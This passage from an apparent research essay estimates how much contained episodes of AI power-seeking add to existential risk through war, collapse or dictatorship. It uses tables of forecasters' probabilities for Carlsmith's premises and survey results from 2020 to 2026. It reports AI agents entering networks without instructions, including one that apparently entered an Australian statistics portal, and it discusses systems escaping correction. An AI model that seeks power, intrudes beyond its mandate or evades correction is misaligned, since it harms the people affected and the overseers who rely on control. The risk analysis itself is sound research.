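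Its most useful lesson is that attribution can be slow and can depend on the responsible party coming forward. The victim began investigating when OpenAI, the company responsible, contacted it 83 days after the event. In the RAND exercise, attribution took a week, and in that time the players considered mobilising against China. A developer in a hostile country might take longer than OpenAI did, or say nothing, and a government that received such a message from a rival might not believe it.

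The case is much less informative about war. Australia and the United States are allies, the target was a statistics portal, and Albanese could complain directly to the head of the company. None of this would apply if an agent from an American laboratory entered a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan.

More incidents of the same kind wouldn't help much in estimating the chance of war. Twenty episodes without a war would still be statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of war as high as 14% per episode. That calculation also assumes that the twenty resemble the episode of concern, but easily contained incidents are the least likely to start a war. A single serious intrusion between two rival nuclear powers would be more informative than all twenty if there were a record of how long each side took to identify the culprit and what its forces did in the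 meantime.

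## How much probability the indirect pathways add

The indirect pathways add *H* × (1 − *d*) × *q* to an estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI. Published forecasts are enough to calculate *H* × (1 − *d*), the probability of great harm without disempowerment. Nobody has published a value for *q*, but the evidence on war suggests it is well below 1%. If so, the indirect term is negligible compared with Carlsmith's 5.1% but a noticeable fraction of the superforecasters' much lower figure.

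### Eleven estimates of the branch

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects the forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from readers of Carlsmith's draft. Nine of them gave a probability for every premise. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, and the table uses the medians from their final round in May 2023. All the figures are forecasts made between 2021 and 2023 about events by 2070. The last column gives the value of *q* at which the indirect risk would equal the direct risk.

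| Forecaster | All six premises | Great harm without disempowerment | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Levinstein | 11.4% | 12.7% | 90% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 5.1% | 8.1% | 63% |
| Eli Lifland | 30.0% | 7.9% | above 100% |
| Neel Nanda | 9.0% | 5.2% | above 100% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 4.4% | 80% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
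| Daniel Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 2.3% | above 100% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.3% | 32% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 0.4% | above 100% |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.004% | 0.5% |

Apart from Thorstad, the forecasters disagree much less about the probability of the branch than about the probability of catastrophe. Pessimists tend to give high probabilities to every premise, including disempowerment, so they expect a lot of damage but think people are unlikely to contain it. Kokotajlo's probability that premises 1 to 4 all hold is about three and a half times Carlsmith's, but he also gives disempowerment 95%, so his branch is less than a third the size of Carlsmith's.

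The superforecasters' 9.9% is less reliable than it looks, because it is the product of the group's medians, which isn't the same as the median member's answer. The spreadsheet Carlsmith published includes the individual forecasts the superforecasters made in September 2022, before any group discussion. Twenty of the 21 gave enough numbers to calculate their own probability for the branch. The median of those 20 results is about 2.5%, whereas multiplying that round's medians gives 7.4%. Six of the results are below 0.3%, and one is 65%. If the final round followed the same pattern, a typical superforecaster's probability for the branch would be nearer 3% than 10%.

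### Why the term matters most to people who doubt disempowerment

The two risks are equal when the two branches contribute the same amount:

(1 − *d*) × *q* = *d* × *c*, so *q* = *d* × *c* / (1 − *d*)

*H* cancels because both branches start from the same worlds. On Carlsmith's estimates, the indirect risk would equal the direct risk only if 0.40 × 0.95 / 0.60, or 63%, of the worlds that avoided disempowerment ended in existential catastrophe anyway, a view nobody defends. On the superforecasters' estimates, the required share is 0.05 × 0.40 / 0.95, or about 2%. For Lifland, Nanda, Kokotajlo and the anonymous engineer, the indirect risk would be smaller than the direct risk even if every world that avoided disempowerment ended in existential catastrophe.

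Doubts about the earlier premises don't have this effect. Garfinkel's 0.4% and the superforecasters' 0.2% are similar estimates reached for different reasons. Garfinkel expects APS systems to arrive late and gives only a 15% probability to alignment being hard, so the trillion dollars of damage has a probability of just 1.8% in his forecast. The superforecasters put it at about 10%, and their estimate for catastrophe is low mostly because they expect humanity to keep its power afterwards. So they, more than Garfinkel, need a view on what else could follow the damage.

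The term may not be worth calculating even when the break-even value is low. Thorstad's break-even value is 0.5%, the lowest in the table, but his branch is so small that a *q* of 100% would add only 0.004 percentage points.

The superforecasters' break-even value also depends on which figure for direct risk we use. When asked for the probability that all six premises are true, they gave 1%, which is five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. If we use 1% as the direct risk, the break-even *q* is about 10%.

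The break-even value also depends on premise 6. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as substantially a question of philosophy and ethics, and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment but keeps Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6 gets a break-even value of 5%.

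Whether a low figure for premise 6 should also lower *q* depends on the reason for it. Aschenbrenner gives 50% because he thinks the AI systems that escaped correction would probably have only subtly wrong values, which might even be better than ours. Tarsney thinks that in some of these scenarios people should have handed over power but didn't. Neither argument is a reason to lower *q*, because neither bears on how catastrophic a nuclear war would be. But a forecaster who gave a low figure because they think very few events could destroy humanity's potential should lower *q* too, since the same high bar applies to wars and dictatorships.

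Reasons for doubting disempowerment can also raise or lower *q*. Aschenbrenner thinks correction will be fairly easy because of good cybersecurity, control over computing power, help from other AI systems and competition among many developers. The first three should make an episode shorter and less frightening, and so less likely to cause a war. Competition makes it harder for any one system to take over, but if the developers are in hostile countries, it also gives each government somebody to blame, which could make war more likely. A superforecaster who expects people to contain rogue systems by patching software should use a lower *q* than one who expects them to bomb data centres.

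### A worked value of *q*

Suppose that an average episode in the branch adds ten percentage points to the chance of a great-power war. That would roughly triple the 5% chance for an ordinary decade in Stephen Clare's model. The average could come from one episode in five adding fifty points and the rest, such as a long series of banking failures, adding nothing. If 3 to 6% of great-power wars are existential, as Clare's figures imply, then *q* is 0.3 to 0.6%.

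| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Great harm without disempowerment | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Added risk at *q* = 0.3 to 0.6% | 0.02 to 0.05 points | 0.03 to 0.06 points |
| Direct risk from multiplying the premises | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Proportional increase in the estimate | 0.5 to 1% | 14 to 29% |

An increase of 0.05 percentage points is far too small to matter for Carlsmith, whose estimate moved by whole points with his mood. For the superforecasters, the same assumptions raise the estimate obtained by multiplying the premise probabilities by up to about a quarter, but they raise the group's own 1% estimate by only 3 to 6% of its value.

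The calculation covers only war. If an episode also doubled the chance that somebody tried to make their rule permanent, the 80,000 Hours figures for stable totalitarianism would add about 0.3 percentage points to *q*. That would bring *q* to 0.6–0.9% and the added risk to 0.05–0.07 percentage points for Carlsmith and 0.06–0.09 for the superforecasters. The totalitarianism figure is weaker than the war figure, and collapse probably adds less than either war or totalitarianism. These results are not net effects on total risk.

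Adding one percentage point to Carlsmith's total requires a *q* of about 12%, twice the highest value it would have if every episode caused a war of average danger. Even if a war deadlier than the Second World War carried a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, the top of the range, the average episode would have to raise the chance of such a war by about 60 percentage points. An episode that struck nuclear command systems in the middle of a crisis might do that. It seems very unlikely that the average episode would, since Carlsmith's threshold also covers damage that builds up from many smaller failures.

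The superforecasters' break-even value of 2.1% is easier to reach. At the same 20%, it would take an increase of 10 or 11 percentage points in the chance of a war on that scale. A reader who accepts their premises and has a bleak view of modern war could reasonably think that most of the risk from power-seeking AI is indirect.

### If capable agents have already arrived

By late 2026, AI agents were carrying out long tasks, doing original research and breaking into networks without instructions, and companies were deploying them as fast as they could. How well these agents understand their strategic position is still debatable, but it makes sense to try assigning a probability of 1 to both premise 1, that APS systems are feasible, and premise 2, that there are incentives to deploy them.

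Carlsmith's *H* then rises from 13.5% to 26%, his direct risk becomes 9.9%, and his branch becomes 15.6%. For the superforecasters, the branch rises from 9.9% to 13.8% and the direct risk rises to 0.3%. The estimates change most for people whose optimism rested on long timelines. Aschenbrenner had given premise 1 only 25%, and his branch rises from 4.2% to 20.8%, above Carlsmith's. Garfinkel's rises from 1.3% to 5.3%.

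The break-even values stay the same. With *q* at 0.3 to 0.6%, the indirect pathways now add 0.05 to 0.09 percentage points to Carlsmith's estimate and 0.04 to 0.08 to the superforecasters'. Adding a full point to Carlsmith's estimate requires a *q* of 6.4% instead of 12%, which is still higher than *q* would be if a war of average danger were certain to happen.

The experts surveyed in April and May for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) were more cautious about timelines. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Together these imply about a 60% chance by 2065. This is close to Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1, but the two estimates are for different kinds of system. The panel's AGI has to outperform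 a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour, whereas an APS system has to beat the best humans at only some tasks that confer power.

The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI is improving. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR had already credited one model with 3.1 hours.

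A bigger problem is that the calculation leaves the probabilities of the other premises unchanged. Carlsmith gave those probabilities for a world in which APS systems arrive at some unknown time before 2070. If they arrived by 2026, alignment researchers had less time to prepare, and more than forty years remain for something to go wrong. Both are reasons to raise the probabilities of premises 3 and 4, and a larger *H* would enlarge the branch further. But if early arrival also makes disempowerment more likely, the branch could end up smaller.

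### Judgements that might reveal *q*

Another way to estimate *q* is to subtract a forecaster's probability of takeover from their probability of AI catastrophe in general. Lifland gives 30% for takeover and 35 to 40% for AI catastrophe in general, a gap of 5 to 10 points, but his whole branch has a probability of 7.9%. For indirect pathways to explain a 5-point gap, *q* would have to be 63%. They could not explain all of a 10-point gap, because that is more than the probability of the branch.

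The gap is larger still for Kokotajlo, whose premises multiply to 43.5% but who put the overall risk at 65%. The difference probably reflects his worry about the multi-stage fallacy and some deference to people more pessimistic than himself. At most 2.3 percentage points of it could come from indirect pathways.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a fuller breakdown in 2023. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He divided it like this:

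- 22 points for AI takeover, including 7 for takeovers by systems that earlier AI systems had built
- 9 points for most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism
- 15 points for other failures, such as permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people "driving ourselves crazy"

In Christiano's estimate, 24 of the 46 percentage points don't involve a takeover. If a tenth of that probability came from outcomes that began with a contained episode, indirect pathways would add 2.4 points, around fifty times as much as in the worked example for Carlsmith. Christiano doesn't say what the share is. He attributes these outcomes to building AI or to the rapid technological change that follows, and that change could start a war without any AI system seeking power. He warned that his numbers change from day to day and should be treated as having about half a significant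 figure.

One reader replied with a similar figure for takeover, about 24%, but was more sceptical about the other routes, arguing that the world is robust and somebody would have to work to derail it. Christiano largely agreed about extinction but not about other failures, where he saw no feedback that would keep the world on course. If he is right, *q* should be lower for war and collapse than for lock-in.

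Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked about war separately in a survey published in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the explanation. One scenario was a war between humans that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI. Its median probability was between 10% and 12.5%, as were the medians for the other four named scenarios. The median total for the three scenarios closest to AI takeover was 50%.

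On those medians, war is a fifth to a quarter as likely as takeover to be the cause. Applying that ratio to Carlsmith's 5.1% gives 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points for war, and a *q* of 13 to 16% if every such war followed a contained episode. Most presumably wouldn't, since the scenario would also include, for example, a war that broke out because one country used AI to find another's nuclear submarines. If one in ten did, *q* would be 1.3 to 1.6%, a few times the value in the worked example. The one in ten is a guess, and the respondents were guessing too. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent.

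The superforecasters' supplementary forecasts don't isolate *q* either. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. They put AGI by 2070 at 40%, so this amounts to 2.4%, compared with 1% for all six premises. The extra 1.4 points don't measure indirect risk, because the loss-of-control question allows another 130 years, uses AGI instead of APS systems, and leaves unclear whether a war after a failed takeover counts as loss of control. The gap between the 1% and the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the premises' probabilities isn't indirect risk either, because the 1% covers only worlds where all six premises are true.

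McCaslin and colleagues asked about something closer to a contained episode, in which developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI system (one that cost more than $5 million) because it has been acquiring resources, infiltrating important systems or seeking power in some similar way. The superforecasters gave this a 38% chance by 2050 and thought it would raise the probability of extinction from AI by a factor of 2.4. The experts gave it a 54% chance and a factor of 1.4. Starting from 0.25% for the superforecasters and 16.8% for the experts, these factors imply increases of very roughly 0.35 and 7 percentage points.

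The superforecasters' increase is close to the *q* in the worked example only by coincidence. The forecasts reflect what people would learn from the episode about how dangerous AI is, and they include later takeovers, which *q* excludes. They leave out permanent dictatorships and most wars, because they count only catastrophes in which AI is a proximate cause and the human population falls below 5,000.

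In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on disagreements about AI risk, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, while the concerned group's was 20%. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of outcomes that included large falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Forecasters can evidently doubt that AI will end civilisation this century and still expect it to do terrible harm eventually. But these outcomes need not be permanent or involve power-seeking, so the sceptics' 30% is weak evidence about *q*.

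### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasts suggest that serious AI incidents are likely, but they don't separate contained power-seeking from everything else. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. One of them thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and that most of the probability came from knock-on effects such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The survey had no question about the probability of this indirect pathway.

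The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 thought that, even with practical safeguards, extreme centralisation of power had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. This figure may not reflect the probability of lock-in, because the scale that defined "catastrophic" put authoritarian lock-in at the same level as $100 billion in losses, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

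The most relevant new figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey run from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%. Forecasters mostly expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, so only some of these events would involve power-seeking.

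The 62% gives a rough idea of the risk from episodes below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. If one such event in ten is a case of misaligned power-seeking, *s* is about 6%. If these smaller episodes are also a tenth as likely as larger ones to end in an existential catastrophe, *r* is 0.03 to 0.06%, and the extra term adds 0.002 to 0.004 percentage points. Leaving it out makes little difference unless small episodes are much more dangerous than assumed here.

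The panel also forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything on that scale happened. Comparing these two estimates resembles the method of measuring changes in total risk, but the estimates differ in the assumed speed of AI progress, not in whether contained episodes happen. A death toll of a tenth of humanity is also far below what would make a catastrophe existential.

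Given rapid progress, the median expert also gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a first step towards lock-in, but the forecast doesn't cover how often an AI incident would be the pretext, or whether the new regimes would last.

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median ratio was about two thirds. The experts' written explanations suggest that this ratio partly reflects how they classify catastrophes. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated wars and pandemics as separate dangers.
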